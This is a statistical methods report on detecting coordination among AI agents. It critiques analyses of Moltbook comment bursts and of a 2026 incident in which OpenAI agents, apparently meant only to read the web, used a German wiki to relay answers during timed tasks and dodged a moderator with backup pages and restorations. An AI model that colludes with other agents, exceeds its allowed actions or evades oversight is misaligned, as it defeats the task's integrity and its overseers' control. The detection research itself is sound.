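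A more basic weakness of the filter is that it keeps the strongest 0.5% of links even in a forum where nobody coordinates. Pacheco and colleagues left a comparison with shuffled data to future work. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) has since provided one by randomizing which accounts used which targets while preserving each account's activity and each target's popularity.

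In hashtag data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. A similarity that high occurred by chance less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. For two equally active accounts, the median similarity under the null model rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses each to over 0.9 at 500.

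Activity matters just as much on Moltbook. Subtext and cybercentry shared the most posts in Mukherjee and colleagues' data, 211, but they were also the two most active agents, with 2,204 and 1,671 comments. If they had commented at random across the dataset's 57,465 posts, they would have shared up to 64. Another pair, ahmiao and moltalphahk, shared only 131 posts. But neither was among the ten most active agents, so each wrote at most 872 comments, and random commenting would produce no more than about 13 shared posts.

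The second pair is the better lead because its overlap is at least ten times the expected amount, compared with about three times for the first. A feed that steers everyone to the same posts would raise the expected overlap for both pairs.

### Choosing a time window

Shared targets are stronger evidence of coordination if the accounts act on them at nearly the same time. Most methods therefore count a shared target only if both actions fall within a set time window, but researchers don't agree on how long the window should be.

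Panayiotou and colleagues tested time windows from ten seconds to a day on reposts from 14 labelled influence operations. With the shortest windows, the groups dominated by an operation's accounts often contained hardly anyone else, but for some campaigns, such as one from Armenia, such groups almost never appeared. Longer windows made slower campaigns detectable but increasingly mixed in ordinary users who had reposted the same content. Overlapping consecutive windows made little difference, even though a fixed boundary can separate two actions that are seconds apart.

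A short time window is better at catching scripts than agents on timers. If five agents with one owner each woke every four hours at its own time and commented on a given post at its first visit, all five would reach the post within the same ten minutes only about once in 70,000 posts. A ten-minute window would therefore almost never catch them, even though they would share every target.

### Bursts of comments on Moltbook

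Mukherjee and colleagues applied this idea to 30 days of Moltbook data. They define a coordination episode as at least k distinct agents acting on one post or comment within Δ minutes, with defaults of k = 5 and Δ = 10. The burst must come soon after the target is posted. They merge overlapping windows into a single episode. If six agents comment at minutes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11, the first five form one qualifying window and the last five form another, so all six belong to one 11-minute episode. The first and last agents therefore count as partners even though they commented more than ten minutes apart.

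Every two agents in an episode then get an edge. Its weight is the sum of log(1 + |E|) over all the episodes they shared, where |E| is the number of agents in the episode. This factor grows with the size of the episode, although the paper describes it as a way to give large swarms less weight. With natural logarithms, a shared episode of five agents adds 1.79 to an edge's weight, and one of 500 adds 6.22. The larger episode contains 124,750 pairs, so it adds about 776,000 to the graph's total weight, compared with 18 for the smaller one. Using 1/log(1 + |E|) instead would fit the stated aim better, but the larger episode would still add about 20,000 to the total and the smaller one 5.6.

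In the resulting graph, 97% of agents form a single connected component. Without a strict filter, the last step of Pacheco and colleagues' method would classify nearly all agents as one coordinated group.

The default rule found 5,479 episodes on posts, averaging 8.78 agents each, for a total of about 48,000 participations in a dataset of 101,500 comments. The dataset seems to contain few or no votes, so nearly half of all comments must belong to an episode. A rule that flags so much activity is probably detecting ordinary commenting.

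Some of the episode statistics can't be right. The paper gives an average duration of about four minutes but also reports that 98.33% of episodes lasted less than 24 hours. If the other 1.67% lasted at least a day, they alone would bring the average to at least 24 minutes. The 13 episodes on comments average 4.15 agents, although the rule requires five.

### Do bursts make posts more successful?

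Mukherjee and colleagues compared posts that had an episode with posts that did not, matched by submolt and time of creation. Posts with an episode had 506% more engagement in their first five days (about six times as much). They also had 243% more exposure (about 3.4 times as much), measured by how often they appeared in snapshots of the feed. The paper presents both figures as associations, not effects of coordination.

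The engagement figure is partly circular, because a post qualifies by attracting comments early and the outcome is its number of early comments. The dataset averages 1.77 comments per post. If the matched posts received that many, and the coordinated posts received only the 8.78 comments in an average episode and none from anyone else, the difference would already be almost 400%.

A fairer test would start counting when the episode ends and leave out the agents that took part in it. It would compare the post with others that had as many comments by then but had received them more steadily.

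Exposure is a better outcome to measure, since a burst of comments doesn't automatically add to it. But agents comment on what the feed shows them, so a prominent place in the feed may have caused the burst. The snapshots are 10.5 hours apart on average, too far apart to show which came first.

The exposure figure is also inconsistent with the post counts. The paper reports that 87% of coordinated posts appeared in at least one snapshot. If there were 5,479 coordinated posts, about 4,800 would have appeared, but the 31 snapshots contain only 3,100 appearances in total. The paper's count of coordinated posts that appeared in a snapshot is 80.04, which is not a whole number and would imply about 92 coordinated posts overall.

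Leaving out accounts linked to the platform reduced the differences to 365% for engagement and 105% for exposure across 2,375 posts. The dataset attributes 2,328 agents to one X handle, mattprd, and Mukherjee and colleagues explain that Moltbook's creator made many agents for maintenance and testing. The ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion, including eudaemon_0, are all listed under this handle. Removing the most popular authors would shrink the engagement figure whether or not any agents had coordinated. If the dataset attributes some of these agents to the wrong handle, the exclusion also removes ordinary accounts.

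Di Marco and colleagues measure influence in a way that avoids some of this circularity. In each of 49,331 reconstructed retweet cascades from the 2019 British election, they counted the ordinary users who retweeted directly from a coordinated account. They compared that count with the most users the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions in the cascade. The coordinated accounts had little influence by this standard. Results varied widely in retweet networks from state-backed campaigns, where some operations did as well as accounts chosen for their central positions. A large coordinated group can therefore have a small effect, which is a reason not to treat the Moltbook figures as a measure of coordination's effect.

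### Changing k and Δ

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds:

| k | Δ (minutes) | Episodes on posts | Extra early engagement | Extra exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7,485 | 487% | 185% |
| 3 | 10 | 5,010 | 436% | 166% |
| 5 | 5 | 3,040 | 413% | 126% |
| 5 | 10 | 5,479 | 506% | 243% |
| 7 | 5 | 3,211 | 402% | 112% |
| 7 | 10 | 2,058 | 352% | 102% |

Posts with episodes did better under all six definitions, but the circularity affects all six, so their agreement adds little evidence. The default setting produces the largest differences in both columns.

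The episode counts are harder to explain. Any five agents that act within five minutes also act within ten, so a longer window can't reduce the number of posts that qualify, but it can reduce the number of episodes by merging separate bursts. This could explain why the episode count falls from 7,485 to 5,010 when k is 3 and from 3,211 to 2,058 when k is 7. But when k is 5, the count rises from 3,040 to 5,479.

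At ten minutes, the count rises from 5,010 to 5,479 as k goes from 3 to 5, although a higher k should also disqualify posts. If the count is of episodes, the stricter rule could have raised it by splitting a long episode into several shorter ones. However, another part of the paper states that 5,479 is a number of posts, and splitting episodes would not explain an increase in posts.

The two rows for k = 5 may have been swapped. Switching them back would make the counts fall steadily as k rises at both window lengths, and the longer window would always give fewer episodes. The headline results would then be for the five-minute window. Anyone who reuses the 5,479 episodes should first recalculate them from the published data.

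### How many bursts chance would produce

Independent agents sometimes arrive together. Suppose a post draws two commenters on average in its first ten minutes, and each arrives independently of the others. The number of arrivals then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of five or more is

1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6 + 2⁴/24) = 5.3%

Over 57,465 posts, that comes to about 3,000 bursts without any coordination, more than half as many as Mukherjee and colleagues found.

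An average of two is too high for this dataset, which has only 1.77 comments per post over the whole period. But the calculation also assumes that all posts are equally visible, which makes it underestimate how many bursts occur by chance. If a tenth of posts reached a prominent place in the feed and drew an average of six commenters in ten minutes, while the rest drew 0.3, the overall average would be only 0.87. Chance would produce about 120 bursts if every post had that average, but about 4,100 with the uneven feed, nearly all on the prominent posts.

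The number would be higher still if agents woke on similar schedules or if the window were wider. The paper's formula includes actions up to Δ minutes before or after a given moment, which would make the default window 20 minutes long instead of ten.

A better null model would use each post's pattern of arrivals. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, built one for social media data. For every shared item, they measure how soon one account's action follows the other's. They then redraw the times of both accounts' actions from the times at which anyone acted on that item. If a post received most of its comments in one hour, it is no longer surprising that two accounts commented in that hour.

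The choice of null model greatly affects how often an operation can be detected. Iannucci and colleagues compared four null models on 26 labelled influence operations, treating each type of action in each operation as a separate layer. With the model just described, the operation's signal was strong enough for a practical algorithm to detect in 36% of layers. With a model that preserved only the overall period of activity, it was strong enough in 84%. However, the stricter model fails when a post has only two commenters. The redrawn times are then never further apart than the real ones, so the pair can never look suspicious. This would happen often on Moltbook, where many posts get little attention.

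Repeated bursts by the same accounts are stronger evidence of coordination than any single burst. Iannucci and colleagues combine the evidence from all the items that two accounts share. If two accounts comment on one post so close together that independent accounts would be at least that close only 10% of the time, that is weak evidence. If they do so on five posts, the combined probability under independence is about 1%, and on ten posts it is below 0.1%. An episode in the Moltbook data requires only one burst, so agents that appear together in many small episodes deserve far more attention than the episodes themselves.

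A dense group in the network is not enough to show coordination, either. In 51 layers, the signal seemed too weak to detect under the null model that preserves each account's daily habits. A search for dense groups still found one that passed a significance test in 47 of those layers, but only 15 of these groups matched the known operation better than a random selection of accounts would have.

### Shared targets without an agreement

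Agents' targets can overlap more than chance would explain even if the agents never agreed on anything. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 50 agents in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They told ten of them to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and gave the other 40 the views of ordinary users. In one version, the ten knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they regularly proposed tactics in a private channel, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a joint strategy.

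The researchers measured how far pairs of agents reshared the same posts, using weighted cosine similarity as in the example above. The average was 0.11 for ordinary agents, 0.28 for campaign agents that knew only their goal, 0.31 for those that knew their teammates and 0.35 for those that planned together. Most of the difference from ordinary agents was therefore present even when campaign agents did not know their teammates. In that group, 82% of the agents' reshares were of one another's posts, presumably because those posts promoted the same candidate.

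The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the goal because half of the ordinary agents supported the campaign's position and half opposed it. Two agents from opposite sides would have little reason to share the same posts.

In the simulation, the experimenters chose the goal for all ten agents, so they had a common controller and their behaviour counts as coordination. On Moltbook, ten owners could independently tell their agents to promote the same cryptocurrency, which might well produce a similar overlap. The gap between 0.28 and 0.35 is also too small to identify a private agreement in practice. An analyst who finds ten agents with a similarity of 0.3 can reasonably infer that they share a purpose, but not that they communicated.

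### Four accounts that flooded the comments

The most extreme case of synchronized commenting on Moltbook is the flood of comments from EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Mukherjee and colleagues' default rule would miss these four agents unless a fifth commented on the same post at about the same time.

Li counted 131,399 comments by the four accounts, or 32.4% of the 405,707 comments he used for this calculation. Many comments in his full sample have no listed author. The four accounts wrote about 48% of the comments that do.

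Of the 118,455 comments with a usable timestamp, 118,199 date from February 5, 2026, an average of more than one per second that day. The other 256 have earlier dates, including 101 from February 2, when the site was offline according to Li, so some of the timestamps may be wrong.

Comments from at least two of the four accounts appeared on 877 posts. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 4 to 47 seconds. A one-minute window would catch 75.6% of these pairs of comments, while a ten-second window would miss more than half.

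The accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a new post, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. Two unconnected scripts that both monitored new posts would also arrive fairly close together. If each took 12 minutes on average, with exponentially distributed delays, the median gap between them would be a little over eight minutes, and only 8% of gaps would be under a minute. The real gaps are far shorter, which is strong evidence that the accounts depended on each other or on a common program.

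The 12-second gap applies only to the 877 posts the accounts shared, which may hold a small part of their 131,399 comments. If all the comments were on those posts, the accounts left about 150 on each, and many gaps would be short simply because there were so many comments. If the accounts commented only a few times per post, most of their comments were on posts that only one of them visited, and the single-day burst is the main link between them.

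Li also describes a change of tactics, from the 12-second pattern to comments less than a second apart. None of the timestamped comments is later than February 5, so any such change must have happened within that day and can't show operators adapting over time to the platform's defences.

Li attributes the four accounts to a single human controller, but their wording casts doubt on this. The average similarity between comments by the same author was 0.157 for the four accounts and 0.258 for other authors, where higher values mean more alike, so the four accounts' comments varied more than usual. Li describes this as "counter to the single-operator hypothesis" and suggests either several operators or one system with varied prompts. His test of posting regularity, which he uses to detect human control, doesn't help here because it covers posts and not comments.

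The variety rules out a script that pasted the same few sentences everywhere. It is weaker evidence against a single operator, because a language model can write different text for every post it answers. Comments by different members of the group had an average similarity of 0.160, almost the same as the 0.157 within each account. If four people had each set up their own agent, the accounts would probably have had four recognisable styles, with comments more similar within each account than between accounts. The comments show no such difference, which fits one operator who used varied prompts, or several people who used the same program.

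## Testing coordination against chance: the collusion wiki

In mid-2026, thousands of agents used a small German-language wiki to pass each other answers. The evidence is better here than for the four accounts that flooded Moltbook's comments, because nobody outside Moltbook can be sure who ran those. The wiki messages are public, and OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. This makes the wiki a good check on statistical tests for coordination, since the messages show what a test should find.

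### The incident

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen first reported the case on September 4, 2026, for the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. Their report on collusion.wiki, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models. The agents were working on web research tasks with several timed rounds of questions. Their developer meant them to read the web but not write to it. On DSEWiki, a dormant wiki for German programmers, they left answers for one another, asked for missing ones and traded advice about the task. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* uses "collude" in much the same sense as this report.

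*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026), a statistical study of the data the Nightingale researchers released, reports that the agents posted under more than 3,700 names. In one case those researchers documented, an agent gave up some of its own performance to pass information to another that had fallen behind.

Willison (2026) summarised the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The first posts on DSEWiki date from May 24. A volunteer moderator noticed them on June 2 and began deleting pages. Activity jumped on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. On June 19 they noticed that the moderator was working through the pages alphabetically, so they started making backup copies with names that began with ZZZ. Activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst on July 1 and 2. SiliconANGLE reported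 that visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the wiki on June 21, and the Nightingale researchers infer that OpenAI found the agents and shut them down.

OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters reported it. On September 5 the company acknowledged that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It classed the behaviour as misalignment, a failure to follow human intentions, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not give the date. On September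 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

The wiki data record only part of what the agents did. Reuters later reported that the agents had used at least ten more sites, including a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, so two agents that never edited the same page on DSEWiki could have exchanged answers elsewhere. The public data also contain only 14,591 revisions, about four-fifths of the 18,000 posts in the original report.

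Names are an imperfect guide to agents, too. About half of the names referred to OpenAI, and more than one agent could easily have picked a name like "OpenAIResearcher". A single agent could also have posted under several names. Murtuza treats each name as one agent.

### A permutation test on six edits

A wiki page has no reply edges, so Murtuza paired edits. Two edits form a pair if they changed the same page within 24 hours of each other, and the pair is cross-agent if the edits carry different names. A permutation test counts the cross-agent pairs, shuffles the names among the edits at random, and counts again. Repeating the shuffle and count many times shows how many cross-agent pairs to expect if it made no difference who edited what.

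Suppose agents X, Y and Z each made two edits, and the two edits to each page were less than a day apart:

| Page | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X |
| 2 | Y | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z |

Two of the three pairs are cross-agent. There are 90 ways to distribute two Xs, two Ys and two Zs over the six edits. Of these, 48 have three cross-agent pairs, 36 have two and 6 have none. At least two pairs are therefore cross-agent in 84 of the 90 arrangements, or 93%, so this result is no reason to think that Y and Z sought each other out.

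A real dataset has too many possible arrangements to list, so analysts draw a sample of shuffles. To calculate the p-value, they count the shuffles at least as extreme as the real data, add one, and divide by the total number of shuffles plus one. Murtuza drew 2,000 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005.

A test can look for too many cross-agent pairs, too few, or both. Suppose X had made both edits to page 1, Y both edits to page 2 and Z both edits to page 3. No pair would be cross-agent, which happens in only 6 of the 90 arrangements, or 6.7%. A one-sided test for too many cross-agent pairs would give a p-value of 1, so it would miss this pattern. A two-sided test can detect agents that keep to their own pages as well as agents that crowd onto each other's. It commonly doubles the smaller one-sided p-value, which gives 13.3% here.

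### The filter that guaranteed a result

The code for Murtuza's first analysis discarded every same-agent pair before the test began, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were cross-agent. This result, with a p-value of about 0.0005, seemed to confirm the Nightingale researchers' account. The filter makes sense for drawing a network, where only links between different agents matter, and it is easy to reuse the filtered list for the test.

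In the six-edit example, the filter would remove page 1 and leave two pairs, both cross-agent. Shuffling the names keeps both cross-agent in 60 of the 90 arrangements, so the p-value is 67% and the mistake has little effect. The effect grows with the number of pairs. If each pair has a 99% chance of being cross-agent after a shuffle, 1,000 pairs have roughly a 0.004% chance of all being cross-agent. With more than two million pairs, a shuffle will practically never match the filtered data, so the p-value would be close to zero even if the agents had picked their pages at random.

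Murtuza found the error because the number of cross-agent pairs exactly equaled the total number of pairs. The error would be harder to spot if the filter had removed only some of the same-agent pairs. One safeguard is to shuffle the names before running the entire analysis, including the filter. On shuffled data, a sound test gives a result significant at the 5% level about 5% of the time, while the circular test would give one nearly every time.

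The solution is to build the list of pairs without looking at the names. With all other settings unchanged, this can only add pairs, yet Murtuza's corrected list has just 27,162. The drop must come from other changes, chiefly the removal of busy pages and less active agents, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the circular filter.

### Fewer cross-agent pairs than chance

The corrected test covers 6,467 edits by 606 agents, each with at least five edits, and leaves out eight busy pages. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) were cross-agent. That is significantly fewer than chance would produce, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.001 (2/2,001), the smallest that 2,000 shuffles allow. The faulty test also reached this minimum, but it found more cross-agent pairs than chance would produce.

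Murtuza's explanation is that agents often built long pages of links and saved them repeatedly as they went. Each extra save adds same-agent pairs.

The 88.55% share of pairs between different agents is lower than chance would produce. The 606 agents averaged about 10.7 edits each. If they were all equally active and their names were shuffled across the edits, the chance that a given edit's partner had the same name would be 9.7/6,466, or 0.15%. The shuffled data would then contain about 41 same-agent pairs, while the real data contain 3,110. Uneven activity would raise the expected number, but even ten times as many would be only 1.5% of pairs, compared with 11.45% in the real data.

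The test was therefore almost certain to come out this way. If chance already makes 99.85% of pairs cross-agent, coordination can add at most 41 more, while ordinary repeated saving removes thousands. Suppose three agents pass an answer along on one page and each saves the page three times. Their nine edits form 36 pairs, of which 27, or 75%, are cross-agent. Because 75% is below the 99.85% expected by chance, a real exchange of answers would count as evidence *against* coordination.

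Murtuza acknowledges that, with 606 agents of similar size, the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination. It can also miss strong coordination, because shuffling the names leaves every edit's page and time unchanged. If one agent called five others to a page and all six edited it once within an hour, all 15 pairs of edits would be cross-agent before and after any shuffle among those six, so the p-value would be 1. To test whether agents converge on the same pages, an analyst has to randomize the pages or the times instead, as Iannucci and colleagues did with the times of shared posts.

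Murtuza repeated the test with other minimum numbers of edits per agent. The last two columns follow from the published totals and percentages.

| Minimum edits | Pairs | Cross-agent share | Cross-agent pairs | Same-agent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.37% | 58,306 | 3,478 |
| 3 | 42,362 | 91.96% | 38,956 | 3,406 |
| 5 | 27,162 | 88.55% | 24,052 | 3,110 |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.70% | 7,324 | 1,982 |

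The p-value was the minimum possible at all four thresholds, so the fact that it never changed offers only limited reassurance. Murtuza takes the falling cross-agent share as a sign that prolific agents return to their own pages more often. But much of the fall is arithmetic, because an agent with one edit can only belong to cross-agent pairs, so removing it never removes a same-agent pair. Raising the minimum number of edits per agent from one to five removes 59% of the cross-agent pairs but only 11% of the same-agent ones.

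### Relay messages that the test doesn't register

Judging by their messages, the agents were almost certainly trying to help each other. Murtuza flagged 4,320 of the 13,692 revisions in the full analysis (31.6%) as communication between agents. One contains the line "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 is the third round of questions.

An initial search for these messages used ordinary words such as "message", "reply" and "contact", and matched only 33 revisions. Murtuza then read a sample of posts and found that the agents used their own vocabulary. Of the 14,591 revisions in the raw data, 2,868 contained the word "relay", 3,058 referred to a numbered round and 3,592 had a line signed with an agent's name.

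Murtuza checked 132 of the flagged revisions, and each contained at least one of the more distinctive terms, such as "relay", "cohort" or "timer". This rules out the possibility that many flags came from stray @ signs in web addresses. The check is weaker evidence that every flagged revision was a message to another agent, because those terms were already part of the definition. A sample of flagged revisions also doesn't show how many messages the search missed.

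The test and the message count are compatible partly because they cover different edits. The test used fewer than half of the revisions. It left out the wiki's front page, where the messages quoted most extensively in the Nightingale report appeared. It also left out all agents with fewer than five edits, including any that posted one answer and never came back.

Even in the full data, the order of the edits barely distinguishes relay messages from other revisions. About 73% of relay messages came directly after another agent's edit to the same page within 24 hours, compared with about 57% of other revisions. Most of this gap arises because relay messages created pages less often, and an edit that creates a page has no earlier edit to follow. Without page creations, the figures are roughly 89% and 87%. A graph of who edited after whom would therefore have been almost useless for finding the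 messages.

Centrality would also have been a poor guide, because the more central group of agents communicated less. Murtuza grouped the agents by how often they showed each type of behaviour and found two clusters. Agents in the larger one sent relay messages at a substantially higher rate, while those in the smaller one made far more edits and held more central positions in the network. The separation was moderate, with a silhouette score of 0.525 on a scale where 1 means that every agent is much closer to its own cluster than to the other.

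The dataset also records agents restoring what the moderator had deleted. It links 62 revisions, under 53 different names, to the specific deletions they followed. The true number of restorations is probably higher, because the link seems to mark only the first recreation after each deletion and wouldn't count a backup copy under a new name.

The 53 agents that restored pages may have acted independently, since an agent that finds its own page missing may save it again without any agreement with others. Evidence of dependence would be stronger if agents had restored pages that others had written, but Murtuza does not report how often that happened. About 44% of the restorations contained relay vocabulary, so at least some of them were probably part of the exchange of answers.

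Murtuza also measured activity on each page in the seven days before and after a deletion. Across 3,969 deletions, pages averaged 0.6 fewer revisions afterwards, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. Murtuza interprets this as deletion suppressing activity. The p-value makes chance an implausible explanation, but the drop could have other causes. The moderator deleted pages that agents had recently edited, and agents had less use for a page once its round was over. For deletions in the week before June 22, the following seven days also included time after nearly all the agents had stopped. A comparison with similar pages that the moderator had not yet deleted would help separate these effects.

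### Exclusive labels, early filters and broken joins

The circular filter invented coordination. Murtuza's other early mistakes mostly hid it.

Each revision originally received a single label, taken from the first rule it matched. The rule for "coordination" required only that a different agent had made the previous edit to the page within 24 hours. It matched 61.9% of revisions and came early in the order, so many revisions that also fit rarer categories were labeled "coordination" instead. For example, 88% of the edits made within a week of a deletion also match this rule. Four categories, including the one for restored pages, ended up with no revisions. Murtuza replaced the single label with seven yes-or-no signals, so a revision could match several. "Coordination" is still a misleading name for the broadest signal, because two agents independently correcting a welcome page on the same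 afternoon would match it.

Another mistake was to remove agents with few edits before matching revisions to deletions. If only such agents had edited a page, the page disappeared from the analysis, along with any sign that someone had restored it. At least 44 of the 53 agents that restored pages have only one recorded restoration. Computing the signals before filtering keeps these agents in the counts.

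The deletion and revision records also named pages differently. For example, a page listed as "--help" in the deletion record was "dse/--help" in the revision record, so the code could not connect any of the 5,217 deletions to a page's history. Correcting the names connected 3,969 of them. The other 24% remain unmatched, which lowers any count that depends on deletions. A separate date-reading bug silently dropped valid timestamps, 3 of 903 in one test file.

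After all these repairs, the number of restored pages was still zero. The code searched for an event called "recreate", but the dataset has no such event and stores restorations in another field, which Murtuza found by listing the values in the files. A zero in this kind of analysis can easily mean that two files never connected, so an analyst should look at a few matched records before concluding that something didn't happen.

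### Eight pages with 95% of the pairs

Busy pages inflate pair counts, as large submolts did on Moltbook. Adding the eight busiest general pages to Murtuza's corrected data raised the total from 27,162 pairs to 556,513. These eight were 0.3% of the 2,655 pages but accounted for 95% of the pairs. Adding them also raised the cross-agent share from 88.55% to 95.17%.

The busiest page, apparently the wiki's front page, had 2,327 revisions from 342 agents. Many visitors to a wiki will try an edit on the front page or the test page whether or not they care about anyone else's edits. Pairs of agents from such pages mostly reflect visitors arriving at the same place, much as comments on a top Moltbook post reflect a shared feed.

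Murtuza first removed the busy pages from the whole study, which went too far. The front page alone accounts for 17% of the revisions, and the moderator restored it at least nine times after agents had overwritten it. The final version leaves the busy pages out of the pair tests but keeps them when counting messages and restorations. Murtuza could instead have given pages less weight the more edits they had, as Price and colleagues did for large submolts. This would have kept the front page in the pair tests without letting it dominate them.

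### The quadratic assignment procedure

Pairs that share an agent aren't independent, and treating them as if they were can make a coincidence look significant. The quadratic assignment procedure (QAP) addresses this by shuffling whole agents instead of separate pairs. Murtuza traces the idea to Nathan Mantel's 1967 work on disease clusters and David Krackhardt's 1980s papers on social networks.

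The procedure compares two tables that have the same agents as their rows and columns. One could record which agents edited pages together and the other which agents had the same question. Suppose there are four agents, P, Q, R and S, and the only pairs that edited together were P and Q, and R and S. P and Q also had the same question, and R and S shared a different one, so the two tables match perfectly.

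If P shares its question with both Q and R, then Q and R must share it too. A naive test would ignore this constraint and choose two of the six possible pairs at random to share a question. Only one of the 15 ways to do this matches the editing, which gives a p-value of 1/15, or 6.7%, but the constraint makes 12 of the 15 impossible.

QAP avoids impossible arrangements by reordering the agents in one table, moving each agent's row and column together. This keeps an agent's ties together in every shuffle, just as degree-preserving rewiring keeps the number of edges at each node. Four agents have 24 possible orders, and 8 of them reproduce the match, so the p-value is 8/24, or 33%, about five times the p-value from the naive test.

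Murtuza did not run a QAP test and describes one as future work. It could not directly replace the test on the wiki data, because it needs a second table showing which agents had the same question, and somebody would first have to work that out from the posts. A small p-value could also arise without collusion, because agents with the same question need the same sources and could arrive at the same page of useful links without reading what the others had written.

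## One operator, one model or a real agreement

A statistical test can show that accounts act alike more often than chance predicts, but it can't show why. At least five explanations compete.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would help separate it |
|---|---|---|
| One operator runs the accounts | They start, stop and change topic together | Ownership, login and payment records |
| They share a model or prompt | Strangers' agents write the same things without seeing each other's posts | Configuration files, or fresh agents with the same set-up |
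| They share a feed | The overlap shrinks when they see different posts | Logs of what each agent saw |
| One imitates the other | The second account changes when it can't see the first | Hiding one account's posts from the other |
| They have an agreement | Each side continues only while the other does | Their messages, or blocking one side's contribution |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Fifty accounts with one operator will usually share a model, a prompt and a feed too, so evidence of a common model is not evidence against a common operator. Different set-ups can also produce the same outcome, since a few very active agents can shift a discussion as far as many moderately active ones (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*).

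### Influence or prior similarity

Imitation is especially hard to tell apart from prior similarity. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate this in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* with two friends, Ian and Joey. If Joey jumps off a bridge and Ian follows, Joey may have inspired him. But they may have become friends because both enjoy danger, in which case Ian might have jumped anyway. Or the bridge may be collapsing, which makes jumping safer for both.

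Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion is influence that spreads through those ties. Shalizi and Thomas proved that observational data cannot in general separate the two when the trait behind the similarity is hidden. On a forum, the hidden trait could be an owner's instruction.

Suppose half the agents on a forum have instructions to promote a coin and post about it on 60% of days, while the other half post about it on 5% of days. Nine in ten reply ties join agents of the same kind, and no agent's posts influence any other agent. If an agent's neighbour posted about the coin yesterday, both are probably promoters, and the agent posts about it today with probability 51%. If the neighbour didn't post about it, the probability is 24%. This 27-point gap arises because most reply ties join agents of the same kind, but it could be mistaken for influence.

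The direction of replies does not reliably separate influence from shared traits. Using it assumes that shared traits work equally in both directions, so that if B replies to A and A never replies to B, a stronger effect from A to B indicates influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who each named one friend and had no influence on one another. The estimated effects in the two directions still differed, and the difference had the same sign in about 77% of 5,000 runs. This happened because people tended to name friends whose hidden trait was near the middle of the range, so the people named differed systematically from those who named them. On Moltbook, popular authors probably differ from the agents that comment on them, which would create the same problem.

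One solution is to measure the hidden trait, or at least the part of it that drives either behaviour or ties. This is nearly hopeless for people but more realistic for agents, because much of an agent's character is in a named model and a few text files, which a platform could ask owners to submit. Another approach, which Shalizi and Thomas credit to Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis, is to compare A with an account that is just as similar to B but could not have influenced B. If B's posts follow A's more closely than they follow those of a third agent with A's model and prompt, whose posts B never saw, the excess is evidence of influence.

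Even if every trait of the agents were recorded, shared surroundings could still explain why they act alike. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared surroundings as a second source of confounding, alongside homophily. On a forum, the most obvious example is the feed.

Restricting the sample can sometimes show whether communities share vocabulary because language models write alike or because the same agents post in several of them. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that Moltbook's topic communities shared more of their distinctive vocabulary than Reddit's did, with an average overlap of 0.340 against 0.221. When the researchers kept only authors who posted in a single community, the overlap changed a great deal on Moltbook and hardly at all on Reddit. They concluded that the similarity on Moltbook came mainly from the same agents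 posting in several communities. This test can't detect one owner who runs a separate account in each community, because those accounts would all stay in the restricted sample.

### What one operator signal is worth

Zhang and colleagues looked directly for common operators. They flagged 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%), each of which showed at least one of four signals: text identical to another account's, numbered names, overlapping hours of activity, and self-replies. They concluded that the flagged agents belonged to a coordinated campaign.

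The activity signal was each pair's Jaccard similarity over ten-minute windows, meaning the number of windows in which both agents posted divided by the number in which at least one did. VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness had the highest score, 0.953, because both posted in 61 of the 64 windows in which either did. Another 159 pairs scored above 0.5.

Nine days contain 1,296 such windows. If two agents each posted in about 62 of them at random, they would share about three, giving a similarity of about 0.02. Random timing therefore cannot explain the top pair's similarity.

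A shared timer is a more serious alternative. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default. If two strangers' agents post every time they wake, there is a one in three chance that they always post in the same ten-minute window of the half hour. Their similarity would then be close to 1 while both kept running. They would also have to start and stop at about the same time, which is unlikely for any given pair, but 27,270 agents form about 372 million pairs. It would help to know whether the two agents run late together. Separate computers have separate delays, so shared delays would point to one machine or one script.

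The groups found from numbered names depend heavily on the matching rule. Zhang and colleagues found 301 groups with a common prefix and different numbers, but only 15 had ten or more members. Li also removed endings such as "bot" and "ai" before comparing names, and placed 6,823 of 22,020 agents (31%) in groups of three or more. That is more than twice the share that Zhang and colleagues flagged with all four signals combined. One of Li's largest groups has 125 agents with the base name "Gpt", which many people could easily have chosen independently.

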